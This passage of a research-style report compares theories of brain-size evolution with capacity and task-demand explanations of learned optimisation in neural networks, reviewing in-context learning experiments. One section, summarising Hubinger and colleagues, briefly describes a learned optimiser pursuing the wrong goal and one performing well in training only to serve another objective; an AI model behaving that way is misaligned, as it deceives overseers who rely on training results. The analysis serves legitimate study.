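The coefficient c is the same in both. The test is therefore whether, among species with equally steady diets, those with larger brains live in more seasonal habitats, as B does compared with C. Graber uses the logarithm of S as the control, so the match is approximate. If brain size depended only on the steadiness of the energy supply, habitat would make no further difference. The positive result in anthropoids therefore suggests that their brains help them through lean seasons.

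In the other mammals, brains seem to do less to steady the diet than they do in anthropoids, so clever foraging is a less convincing explanation for the link between steady diets and large brains. These mammals are therefore better evidence for an energetic constraint.

Graber suggests several reasons why buffering might be weaker outside the anthropoids. Some species hibernate or live off fat, and when Graber excluded hibernators, the link between brain size and buffering became significant in the combined sample. Species in more seasonal habitats also ate more meat, which is available all year and may not require unusual intelligence to get. Anthropoids also have slower life histories than the other mammals in the sample, with a median age at first reproduction of 1,800 days compared with 364. A long life gives an animal more time to benefit from a brain that takes a lot of time and energy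 to grow.

Measurement error could also explain part of the difference between lineages. Greenness is a poor guide to a predator's food supply, and snow can make a habitat look less productive than it is. Such errors would make real buffering harder to detect in carnivorans than in monkeys.

### When opposite effects cancel

A study that measures how seasonal the habitat is, but not how seasonal the diet is, can miss both effects. For example, a more seasonal forest might raise cognitive demand enough to enlarge a species' brain by 6%, but also make its diet erratic enough to shrink the brain by about 6%. A regression of brain size on habitat seasonality would then show almost no relationship.

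*Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* found no relationship between relative brain size and habitat seasonality in living primates, either across all primates or within strepsirrhines, catarrhines and New World monkeys. The effects of energetic constraint and cognitive demand could have cancelled each other out, or seasonality could have no effect. The diet studies make cancellation more plausible for anthropoids, in which they found signs of both effects.

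In other groups, either energetic constraint or cognitive demand seems to outweigh the other. In *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017) compared 30 frog species and found smaller brains in more seasonal environments. Graber cites a similar result in marsupials. In birds, brains are larger in more seasonal environments.

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the skulls of 1,217 bird species. Their main analysis covered the 835 species that stay in one region all year. Brains were larger relative to body size where plant greenness varied more within the year or more between years, and where snow lay for longer. The results held after the researchers allowed for diet, social behaviour and the length of development.

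The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in overall environmental variation was associated with a brain about 4% larger, and the environmental measures explained only 4% of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. They explained much more in some groups, such as 44% in owls, but that figure comes from only 21 species.

Sayol and colleagues did not record what each species ate from month to month, so their study can't show that large-brained birds had steadier diets. *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, 2017) provides more direct evidence of a benefit. It uses yearly counts of 126 North American land bird species to estimate how much each population fluctuated. Small-brained species had less stable populations in more variable environments, while the populations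 of large-brained species stayed relatively stable everywhere. This fits the idea that larger brains help birds survive bad periods, but it doesn't show that they do so by helping birds find food.

Graber suggests that birds differ from most mammals because they can fly from one food source to another as each reaches its peak. Studying bats could test this explanation, since they should resemble birds rather than other mammals if mobility causes the difference.

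### Two ways to survive a northern winter

Landfowl, the group that includes grouse and pheasants, were an exception in Sayol and colleagues' data, tending to have smaller brains in more variable habitats, although the trend was not significant (p = 0.097). In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) asked whether such species were just statistical noise. They divided the world into six climatic regions and compared the brain sizes of each region's resident birds with random samples from a pool of 1,280 species.

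In most regions, relative brain sizes clustered around the middle of the range. In the coldest and most variable regions, both very large and very small brains were more common than expected, and intermediate ones were almost absent. Birds that breed in these regions but leave for the winter did not show this pattern, which suggests that winter is responsible.

Almost all the small-brained residents could live on coarse plant material such as buds, twigs and conifer needles. This food is plentiful even under snow, but digesting it takes a large gut. These birds also tended to have large bodies, which can store more fat, and to lay many eggs, which helps a population recover after heavy losses. Large-brained residents ate better food and produced fewer young.

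Two such strategies can also cancel out in a regression. Imagine 20 species in mild habitats, all with brains of the expected size, and 20 in harsh habitats, ten with brains 20% larger than expected and ten with brains 20% smaller. The average relative brain size is the same in both habitats, so the regression line is flat, even though no species in the harsh habitats has a brain of the expected size. Among real birds, the large-brained strategy is more common, which helps explain why Sayol and colleagues found a positive but weak relationship.

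Fristoe and Botero propose that a medium-sized brain is the worst size to have in these places, because it uses energy that could have gone to a larger gut or more eggs but is too small to solve the problems of winter. The D, k and M model can't produce this pattern as it stands, because its diminishing returns give each species a single best brain size. Two best sizes could arise if extra brain tissue brought little benefit until the brain was large enough to support a skill such as storing food and remembering where it is.

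However, the case for two strategies is weakened because the comparison with random samples does not account for shared ancestry. Grouse are widespread in the far north and have some of the smallest relative brain sizes of any birds, so this one lineage could account for much of the small-brained group. The apparent limit that brain size places on eating coarse plants also lost significance (p = 0.06) when Fristoe and Botero calculated relative brain size without correcting for ancestry.

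Grouse also bring back the ambiguity that seasonality was supposed to remove, because their diet fits both explanations. Like the leaves a monkey eats, conifer needles provide little energy and take little skill to find. Sayol and colleagues suggest that such a diet both limits the energy available for a brain and makes learning less important. Grouse do show, however, that a steady food supply is not enough for a large brain to evolve.

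### Whether large brains came before the move

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, variable habitats selected for larger brains. But large brains might have evolved in stable habitats and later helped birds colonise variable ones. Either history would result in large-brained birds living in seasonal habitats today.

Sayol and colleagues reconstructed birds' past moves between tropical and temperate regions. In the best-fitting model, the optimal brain size was larger for birds that live all year in temperate regions than for tropical birds. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from this whether the ancestors of temperate birds already had large brains when they arrived.

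Fristoe and colleagues examined whether birds evolved large brains before or after colonising variable habitats. They classed 1,288 resident species as large- or small-brained and as living in stable or variable habitats, then estimated how often lineages had switched between these states. WashU's *Which came first* reports that large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, but that large-brained birds were better at colonising variable habitats. The method infers the switches from living species and has to divide continuous traits into two categories, so it is less conclusive than a record of the ancestors' brains would be.

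Two recent computer simulations addressed the same question. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) simulated foragers that moved around a grid, eating food of some colours and avoiding poison of others. A small network of simulated neurons controlled each forager, and the network's size could evolve over 400 generations. The environments had between one and four seasons, and the colours of food and poison changed with each season. In half of the experiments, larger networks used more energy, and a network of twice the starting size used one extra food item's worth per 100-step trial.

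When network size had no effect on energy use, networks grew in every environment and the number of seasons made no significant difference. When larger networks used more energy, more seasons led to smaller networks. Heesom-Green and colleagues interpret this as support for the expensive brain hypothesis, because foragers in more seasonal environments found less food and so had less energy for a large network.

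The design suggests a different explanation. Foragers could not starve, and the energy a network used was subtracted from their score, so a larger network lowered a poor forager's score by no more than a good forager's. In the model's terms, k was the same in every environment and there was no ceiling M. The smaller networks therefore suggest that extra neurons brought in less additional food when there were more seasons, and that this is why the harder problem did not favour a larger brain.

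In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) then varied when the seasons began. Some populations lived with four seasons from the start, while others first spent at least 100 generations in a stable environment. After 1,100 generations, populations with a stable start generally had larger networks. They also found more food when the seasonal changes were unpredictable, but not when the changes were predictable.

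This shows only that colonisation could produce the pattern seen in birds. Networks barely grew in the stable environment and shrank in the changing ones. The populations that started in the stable environment also had 200 or 300 fewer generations of four seasons in which to shrink, which may partly explain why their networks were larger.

Even if large brains came first, seasonal habitats may have helped to maintain them. Sayol and colleagues argue that a brain that uses so much energy would be unlikely to persist in a harsh habitat unless it was useful there. They add that variable habitats could keep out small-brained newcomers and select for even larger brains in the species that survive. But if brain size increased mostly in stable habitats, lean seasons better explain where large-brained birds can live than why they first evolved large brains.

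## Capacity and task demand as explanations of learned optimisation in neural networks

A similar ambiguity arises in machine learning. A trained neural network may run a search or optimisation process of its own, which researchers call learned optimisation or mesa-optimisation. If larger networks do this more often than smaller ones, the reason may be capacity, which is the range of computations a network can represent given its parameters, depth and working memory. Another possible reason is task demand, meaning features of the training task that make a learned optimiser score better than memorised answers or fixed rules.

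### Training and learned optimisation

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers don't set these by hand. They choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training data, and an algorithm lowers it in small steps. In the usual algorithm, gradient descent, each step changes a weight w by

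w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small step size. The algorithm lowers the weight if raising it would increase the loss, and raises it if that would reduce the loss. After many steps the network does well on the training data, though nobody has specified how it does so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent on a training objective as the most salient selection pressure in making today's most powerful AI systems.

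Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced learned optimisation as a distinct problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call gradient descent the base optimiser because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. The trained network is also an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. A network that recognises photographs probably runs no search either, whereas one that compared possible lines of play before each chess move would be an optimiser.

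The distinction matters for safety because training scores a network's outputs, not its internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either objective would earn the full reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to the wrong place. They also describe a more dangerous case, in which a capable learned optimiser performs well in training only because that serves some other objective.

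Their main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that spread, but people pursue food, company and comfort, and may decide not to have children. They offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

### Conditions that permit learned optimisation and conditions that reward it

Hubinger and colleagues divide the conditions for learned optimisation into those about the task and those about the base optimiser. A more useful division here is between conditions that permit learned optimisation and conditions that select for it, just as a diet can permit a larger brain or select for one.

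Greater capacity permits learned optimisation because it lets a network represent more algorithms, some of which may be optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues add that this makes a learned optimiser more likely only if training favours one. Working memory helps similarly, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a search. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering has some of this ability.

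Training must also be able to reach the optimiser. Gradient descent makes a series of small changes, most of which have to lower the loss. Half of a search procedure may be useless, so a network could have the capacity for an excellent optimiser that training never finds.

The main condition that rewards learned optimisation is task diversity, the number and variety of distinct tasks in the training data. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a search would add nothing. Chess has far too many positions for rules tuned in advance to cover them all well, but a search can work on the current position. In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi used a search built in by their programmers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something similar.

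Pressure for simple solutions can also favour search, even without diverse tasks. A list of every turn in one long maze may take more information to specify than a general method for solving mazes. If training favours compact solutions, it may produce a network that can solve any maze after seeing only one. A task that involves predicting people might also lead a network to learn search, because people plan, and a network that can represent their planning could use the same computation to make its own plans.

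Other features of training reduce the benefit of learning to search. The network gains less by learning a search procedure if programmers already supply one. Penalising computing time also favours rules worked out in advance over a search that has to run again on each input.

### A model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to sketch the effect of task diversity. Optimisation can happen during training or when the network runs, and they measure both in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so ten bits are enough to pick one plan out of 1,024.

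Suppose that an environment has N different instances, each needing its own policy. Training supplies P bits in total. The network itself supplies x bits on whatever instance it faces, and building a network that can do this uses up f(x) of the training. The rest of the training, P − f(x), goes into tuning responses to particular instances, and it has to cover all N of them. The optimisation that each instance receives is therefore

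(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this as large as possible. One more bit of x adds one bit to every instance but takes f′(x)/N bits of tuning away from each. The best x is where the two are equal:

f′(x) = N

The paper goes no further than the argument that a larger N favours learned optimisation. To get a definite answer, we can assume that f(x) = c·x², so that each extra bit of search is harder to build than the last. Then 2c·x = N, and

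x = N/(2c)

Doubling task diversity N has the same effect on x as halving the building cost c. Similarly, the best brain size in the D, k and M model was D/k, so doubling D had the same effect as halving k.

The resemblance also holds for the ceiling M. The optimiser can use at most P bits, so c·x² cannot exceed P, and x cannot exceed √(P/c). The table shows what happens as each quantity changes.

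| Task instances N | Building cost c | Training P | N/(2c) | Ceiling √(P/c) | Learned optimisation x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 40 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 31.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 20 | 44.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 2,000 | 10 | 44.7 | 10 |
| 80 | 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 160 | 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 80 | 1 | 2,000 | 40 | 44.7 | 40 |

With 20 instances, doubling the training leaves x at 10 because all the extra training goes into tuning. With 80 instances, training limits x, so more training raises it but more diversity has no effect.

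Network size does not appear in the formula, but it could affect two of the terms. A larger network may have more ways to arrive at a working search procedure, which would lower c. Hubinger and colleagues also note that the computing power available when the network runs limits x, and a larger network usually has more computing power. But developers tend to train larger networks on larger and more varied datasets, so N often rises with size. If a survey of existing models found more learned optimisation in the larger ones, the cause could be a lower c, a higher N or both.

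Measuring performance as well as x would help separate them. In the second row of the table, each instance receives 15 bits of tuning and 20 of search. In the third row, each receives 40 bits of tuning and 20 of search, because the search was easier to build and the tuning had fewer instances to cover.

A sudden appearance of learned optimisation would also fail to show whether capacity or task demand caused it. Suppose that a search procedure is useless until training has used F bits to build its basic parts, so that f(x) = F + c·x² for any x above zero. Building the procedure is then worthwhile only if N is greater than 2√(cF). With c = 1 and F = 400, x stays at zero until there are 40 instances and then jumps to 20. An experimenter who raised N would see this threshold and might attribute it to diversity, but lowering c or F at a fixed N could also produce a jump.

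Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It rests on the strong assumptions that a bit of search is worth exactly as much as a bit of tuning and that tuning for one instance never helps with another. A hundred mazes that can all be solved by one simple rule, such as following the left-hand wall, should therefore count as a single instance, so N can be much smaller than the number of examples in the training data.

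### How far the comparison with brains holds

Several works connect brain evolution with AI, and most of them focus on demand. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, use hypotheses about our ancestors' changing environments to propose how complex surroundings might lead artificial agents to acquire new skills. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on the social brain hypothesis in a similar way. On energy, Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, expects the needs of brains to have little to do with those of AI built from scratch. None of these works applies the dispute over diet and brain size to learned optimisation. This report introduces that comparison, which is only partly sound.

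The biggest difference is that brain tissue uses energy every day, whereas using more of a network's weights does not ordinarily raise the loss, which measures only errors. In the terms of the brain model, k is close to zero during training, and the designers choose M, the network's size, before training starts. Any use of the available capacity that reduces errors is then worthwhile, however slight the benefit. The c in the model of learned optimisation differs from k because it applies only once, while training builds the search procedure.

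Training often includes partial substitutes for a running cost. The most common is weight decay, which in its simplest form adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Weight decay penalises large weights rather than the number of weights. A single weight of 2 adds 4λ to the loss, while four weights of 0.5 that act on the same signal have the same combined effect and add only λ. Weight decay can therefore favour spreading a computation over more weights, which is the opposite of the effect energy use has on a brain. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. This favours compact solutions, but it isn't equivalent to a fixed penalty per weight.

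In the seasonal foraging simulations of Heesom-Green and colleagues, networks that evolved without a penalty for size became larger than those that evolved with one, but they did not find significantly more food in any of the four environments. Random mutations could add neurons but never directly delete them, so the networks may have grown whether or not the extra neurons were useful. Without a penalty for size, a large network is therefore poor evidence that its task required one.

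Larger networks cost more to train and run, so developers have reason to build one only if they expect it to perform better. Differences in size between commercial models may therefore reflect a balance of costs and benefits, as differences in brain size between species do. But developers strike this balance by forecasting, and gradient descent plays no part in it.

The comparison should also match brain size with x, the amount of search a network does, rather than with the network's size, which is a possible explanation and not the outcome to be explained. The amount of search is much harder to measure than brain size. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "optimiser" has no precise general definition and that researchers have only a limited ability to interpret what happens inside a network.

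Evolution also differs from gradient descent in that it selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it adds pressure for compact designs, which may favour optimisers. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it lacks this source of pressure. The fact that evolution produced animals that plan is therefore weaker evidence that neural networks will learn to optimise than it may seem.

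### When spare capacity favours memorising

In the D, k and M model, more energy never reduces the best brain size. Giving a neural network more capacity, however, can make learned optimisation less likely, because a network with spare capacity may memorise the answers instead.

Suppose that the training data contain 50 mazes, each with 1,000 left or right turns. Listing every turn takes 50,000 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that networks of the type used for language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so the list would need about 14,000 parameters. Suppose also that a general search procedure would need 5,000. A network with 4,000 parameters has room for neither, one with 10,000 has room only for the search, and one with 20,000 has room for both. Increasing capacity from 4,000 to 10,000 parameters therefore makes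 learned optimisation possible, but increasing it to 20,000 removes a reason for it, because the network can memorise the turns instead.

Hubinger and colleagues expected greater capacity to make optimisers easier to find, but they also expected a tight limit on size to push training towards compressed solutions, such as search.

A network with room to memorise the answers may still learn the general rule first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, propose that this depends on which solution training reaches sooner. In their arithmetic experiments, some networks with ample room to memorise learned the rule straight away, and only larger networks memorised first. On this account, capacity matters partly because it changes how fast a network learns, which a count of parameters and bits does not measure.

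Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a similar competition for in-context learning, a network's improvement on a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The network can identify which of its training tasks the examples come from, or it can use a general method that also works on new tasks. In outline, their formula is

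preference for memorising = loss that memorising saves − extra complexity of memorising

The first term grows with training, so a network may use the general method at first and stop using it later. Having more tasks makes memorising more complex, which favours the general method. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also links low task diversity with memorising.

In the fits by Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorised more. The smaller penalty therefore led to more of the complex solution, as a lower k leads to a larger brain, but here the complex solution was memorisation. The general method is also not always a search. In one of their tasks, predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls, it amounts to counting the colours drawn so far.

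Whether added capacity encourages or discourages learned optimisation may also depend on the kind of capacity. Memorising answers mainly requires parameters, while search requires depth or working memory to carry out its steps in sequence. Widening a network could therefore encourage memorising, and giving it more steps could encourage search, even if both changes added the same number of parameters.

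### What broad competence requires

The most developed argument from task demand is a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It shows that a sufficiently competent agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue goals) must have learned how its environment works.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent can observe all of them and can get from any state to any other. The rules never change, and each is a probability p that a given action in one state leads to another. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then a second, or a choice between such sequences. An agent is competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

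Under these conditions, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out every p to within

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a p of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. When n is 2, the limit is 0.75, which is too high to be of much use. An agent that succeeds at long sequences must therefore have an accurate model of its world, even if it fails fairly often.

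The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, if a door opens on 30% of pushes, the agent may aim for it to open more than k times in 100 pushes, or at most k times. A perfect agent picks the first option for every k below 30 and the second from 30 upwards, so the 30% can be recovered from the point where it switches. The proof needs only n goals of this kind rather than every possible goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, so such agents need no world model.

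An agent can have a world model without being an optimiser. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could work out the probabilities from its entries. But looking up an entry involves no search, and Hubinger and colleagues say that a purely tabular system can never be a learned optimiser.

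Such a table would be impractically large. With 20 states, there are more than ten trillion sequences of ten states to visit. A network that handled most of them would need a compact method, and planning with a world model is an obvious candidate. This step from model to optimiser depends on limited capacity as well as demand, and the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem also assumes that the network is competent at its tasks, rather than that the tasks are demanding. It therefore doesn't apply to a network that is too small to reach the required standard, however varied its training. If a large network acquires a world model and a small one trained on the same tasks does not, the theorem still holds, and capacity explains the difference.

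Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, extend the argument to agents that have to discover which environment they are in. Suppose two mazes contain an identical junction, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that responds only to what it sees at the junction will behave the same way in both mazes and do badly in at least one. To do nearly as well as possible in both, an agent's memory at the junction must differ between the mazes. Yamin and colleagues can recover the local rules of each maze from that memory only by also assuming that it can predict the results of various test goals. The task thus determines what an agent has to remember, but the agent can meet that demand only if its design gives it a memory.

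Richens and colleagues also apply their result to animals. They suggest that it could remove the need for theories in which social complexity (as Dunbar argues) or uncertain resources drove the evolution of advanced cognition. Their proof uses simple navigation tasks with a single agent, and an animal would have to succeed at such tasks without practice if failure could kill it. This supports the view that cognitive demand need not be social. But the theorem describes what a competent animal must have learned and does not explain why some lineages became competent. It also leaves open which animals faced such tasks, and whether others faced them but lacked the energy for a brain that could solve them.

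## Experiments that vary network capacity and task demand

With neural networks, a researcher can vary capacity and task demand separately, train a new network for each combination, and see which change produces learned optimisation. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on monkeys, which would mean giving one population richer food and another population food that is harder to find, then waiting for their brains to evolve. The guppy selection lines came closest, but the experimenters selected directly for brain size and did not vary the food.

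The simplest design pairs a small or large network with low or high demand, giving four combinations. The table shows where learned optimisation should appear under four possible accounts.

| Network | Task demand | Capacity alone decides | Demand alone decides | Both are necessary | Spare capacity favours memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | No | No | No | No |
| Small | High | No | Yes | No | Yes |
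| Large | Low | Yes | No | No | No |
| Large | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less likely |

Varying only capacity or only task demand cannot distinguish some of these accounts. Suppose a researcher trains small and large networks on a demanding task and finds learned optimisation only in the large ones. Capacity alone may be enough, or the task may also have to be demanding. To find out, the researcher would need to train a large network on an easy task. Two sound experiments can also give different results for the effect of size, because a network that is too small for one task may have more capacity than another requires.

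### When in-context learning counts as optimisation

Most of these experiments measure in-context learning, because researchers can test for it using only a network's outputs. Whether in-context learning involves optimisation depends on how the network does it.

The clearest case is linear regression. Each example pairs a list of numbers x with a target y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The coefficients w differ from task to task. The network receives several examples from one task and has to predict y for a new x.

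Gradient descent can solve this problem by adjusting an estimate of w to reduce the squared error on the examples. If the estimate starts at zero, one step with step size η gives

w = η × Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input is

η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_new)

This is a sum of the targets, each multiplied by how closely its input matches the new one. A simple attention layer can compute this sum. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the input and are the main component of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

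A stack of layers can take several steps. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η is 0.1. The estimate of w is 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues presented this idea in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) and found strong evidence that attention-only transformers learn this method when trained on simple regression problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error and so needs fewer steps. Either method would meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimiser, because the network would be searching for coefficients that give a low squared error, which is the objective.

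Other in-context learning does not meet that definition. For example, a network can learn from its input by finding a matching example and copying the label, which involves no optimisation. Correct outputs are also weak evidence of how a network produced them, since different calculations can give the same answer.

### Scrambled images and the need for both factors

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, varied network size and the number of training tasks. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a different random matrix and shuffled the labels. The network saw a sequence of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one. In an unfamiliar task, it could do better than guessing only by learning from the earlier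 images.

An ordinary network that saw one image at a time served as a comparison. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, but it could not handle new tasks. Transformers that saw the whole sequence did learn new tasks, but only if the network was large and the training set contained at least 8,192 tasks. This matches the account in which both factors are necessary.

When the transformer had enough capacity, the number of training tasks determined what it learned. With few tasks, it memorised them and labelled even the first image correctly. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. With many tasks, it learned from the examples even when the images came from a different collection. After 99 examples, a transformer trained on digits labelled 62% of clothing images correctly, compared with 51% for a network trained on the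 same number of examples by ordinary gradient descent and 10% for guessing.

The kind of capacity mattered too. Kirsch and colleagues compared transformers with several other designs and found that working memory predicted performance better than parameter count did. Working memory here is the information a network can carry from earlier examples to its next prediction. In a transformer it grows with the length of the input, so a longer sequence adds memory with almost no extra parameters. Parameter count can therefore understate the effect of capacity on in-context learning.

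Capacity and demand together did not guarantee that a network would learn a general method. With about 6,000 tasks, some networks memorised and others learned a general method, although the training runs differed only in their random starting points. Training could also stall. In one run, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. Adding tasks lengthened these stalls, and with too many tasks the network was still stuck when training ended after 50,000 steps. The stall disappeared when the researchers used the same labels for part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. Greater task demand can therefore prevent a network from learning a general method in the time available, even if it has the capacity for one.

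These networks learn from examples in the ordinary sense, but the experiment did not examine how. The experiment is evidence about the conditions for general in-context learning, which may or may not involve a search.

### A threshold that rises with network size

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression, where they could calculate the best possible answers and compare the network's answers with them. Each task had eight hidden coefficients, and the network received up to 16 examples. They trained the network on a fixed set of M tasks, with new examples each time.

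Two methods are ideal for different purposes. The memorising method stores all M sets of coefficients, scores each one by how well it fits the examples, and averages them with the best-fitting counting most. It gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The general method is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients directly from the examples:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y contains their targets, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. This method does best on new tasks and does not use the training set's particular tasks.

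With few tasks, the network's predictions matched the memorising method, but with many they matched ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. To find where this change happened, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more examples of the same tasks. The extra training moved the network towards memorising when the number of tasks was below a task-diversity threshold, and towards ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their base network, which had eight layers and a width of 128, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a small network with four layers and a width of 64.

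These thresholds imply the following pattern.

| Training tasks | Small network moves towards | Base network moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Memorising | Memorising |
| 8,192 | The general method | Memorising |
| 65,536 | The general method | The general method |

With 8,192 tasks, only the small network moves towards the general method, which is the opposite of Kirsch and colleagues' result. The two results are consistent if a network needs a minimum capacity to learn the general method but tends to memorise tasks above some higher capacity. Kirsch and colleagues' smallest transformers were probably below the minimum. Both of Raventós and colleagues' networks were above it for problems with eight coefficients, but for problems with 32 coefficients the researchers needed a larger network, with 12 layers and a width of 256, to match ridge regression.

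Limited storage alone doesn't seem to explain why networks switch from memorising to the general method. By a standard approximation, a transformer's layers contain 12 × layers × width² weights, or about 1.6 million for the base network and 0.2 million for the small one. Their thresholds differ by about the same factor of eight, but widening the base network further did not raise its threshold. On Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, both networks at their thresholds could still store every coefficient with at least 20 bits, which is ample precision. Memorising also requires the network to score thousands of stored tasks against each new set of examples, and it may lack the capacity for that.

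Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. This lends some support to the idea that pressure for simple solutions can favour a general method without any increase in task diversity.

The threshold marks where the network becomes able to handle tasks outside its training set, not where optimisation begins. The memorising method resembles a search at least as much as ridge regression does, because it scores candidates against the examples and favours the best. Raventós and colleagues compared only outputs and did not examine which procedure the network used.

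### Whether the threshold is permanent

The most detailed account of how capacity and demand combine is the 2025 work by Wurgaft and colleagues. They trained transformers on regression, on drawing coloured balls from urns and on classifying items, and they varied the number of tasks, the width of the network and the length of training. In full, their formula for the preference for memorising is

γ × N^(1−α) × S − C

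where N is the number of training steps, S is the loss saved, C is the penalty for extra complexity, and γ and α are constants estimated from the data. A third constant sets how steeply the penalty grows with complexity. With these three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very closely, including for combinations of tasks and training time that the researchers had not used to fit it. In regression it explained 97% of the variation on average.

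The formula also predicts when a network will switch from the general method to memorising, which is when the preference reaches zero:

N = (C / (γ × S))^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α is 0.5, so the exponent is 2. If doubling the number of tasks raises C by 50% and leaves S unchanged, the switch takes 2.25 times as long to occur. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the delay grew faster than the number of tasks.

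The urn experiment calls part of Raventós and colleagues' interpretation into question. Even with many training tasks, its networks still drifted slowly towards memorising, so the threshold may partly depend on when training stops. Raventós and colleagues had considered this and trained small networks four times as long, up to two million steps, but the threshold did not change. The formula is consistent with both results. With enough tasks, the memorising and general methods give nearly the same predictions, so S approaches zero and the networks may never switch to memorising.

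Width and the number of tasks both affect C, so a wide network trained on many tasks can behave like a narrow one trained on fewer. The researchers know which factor they changed, unlike in comparisons of species.

The account considers only two methods. It estimates each method's complexity by compressing a program that carries it out, which may be a poor guide to how hard the method is for a transformer to implement. In Song and Ye's 2026 explanation, the outcome depends on which solution training reaches first, so learning speed matters more.

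### In-context learning that fades at fixed capacity

A network can also change methods while its size and tasks stay the same. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 1,600 handwritten characters, with 20 images of each. The network was given eight labelled images and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But each character always had the same label in training, so the network could also memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

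To see which method the network was using, the researchers gave familiar characters new labels, chosen at random for each sequence. Only a network that used the examples could then answer correctly. In a 12-layer transformer, the ability to use the examples rose early in training, then faded as the network came to rely on memorising instead, while the training loss kept falling. Researchers in an earlier study with the same settings did not see the ability fade because they stopped training after 500,000 steps, before it peaked. Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps.

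They also changed other features of the setup, mostly one at a time:

- Depth had no consistent effect, and an 18-layer network reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one.
- Wider networks reached higher peaks and lost the ability more slowly.
- More characters had the same effect as greater width. With 256,000 images in total, 12,800 characters with 20 images each supported in-context learning better than 1,600 characters with 160 images each.
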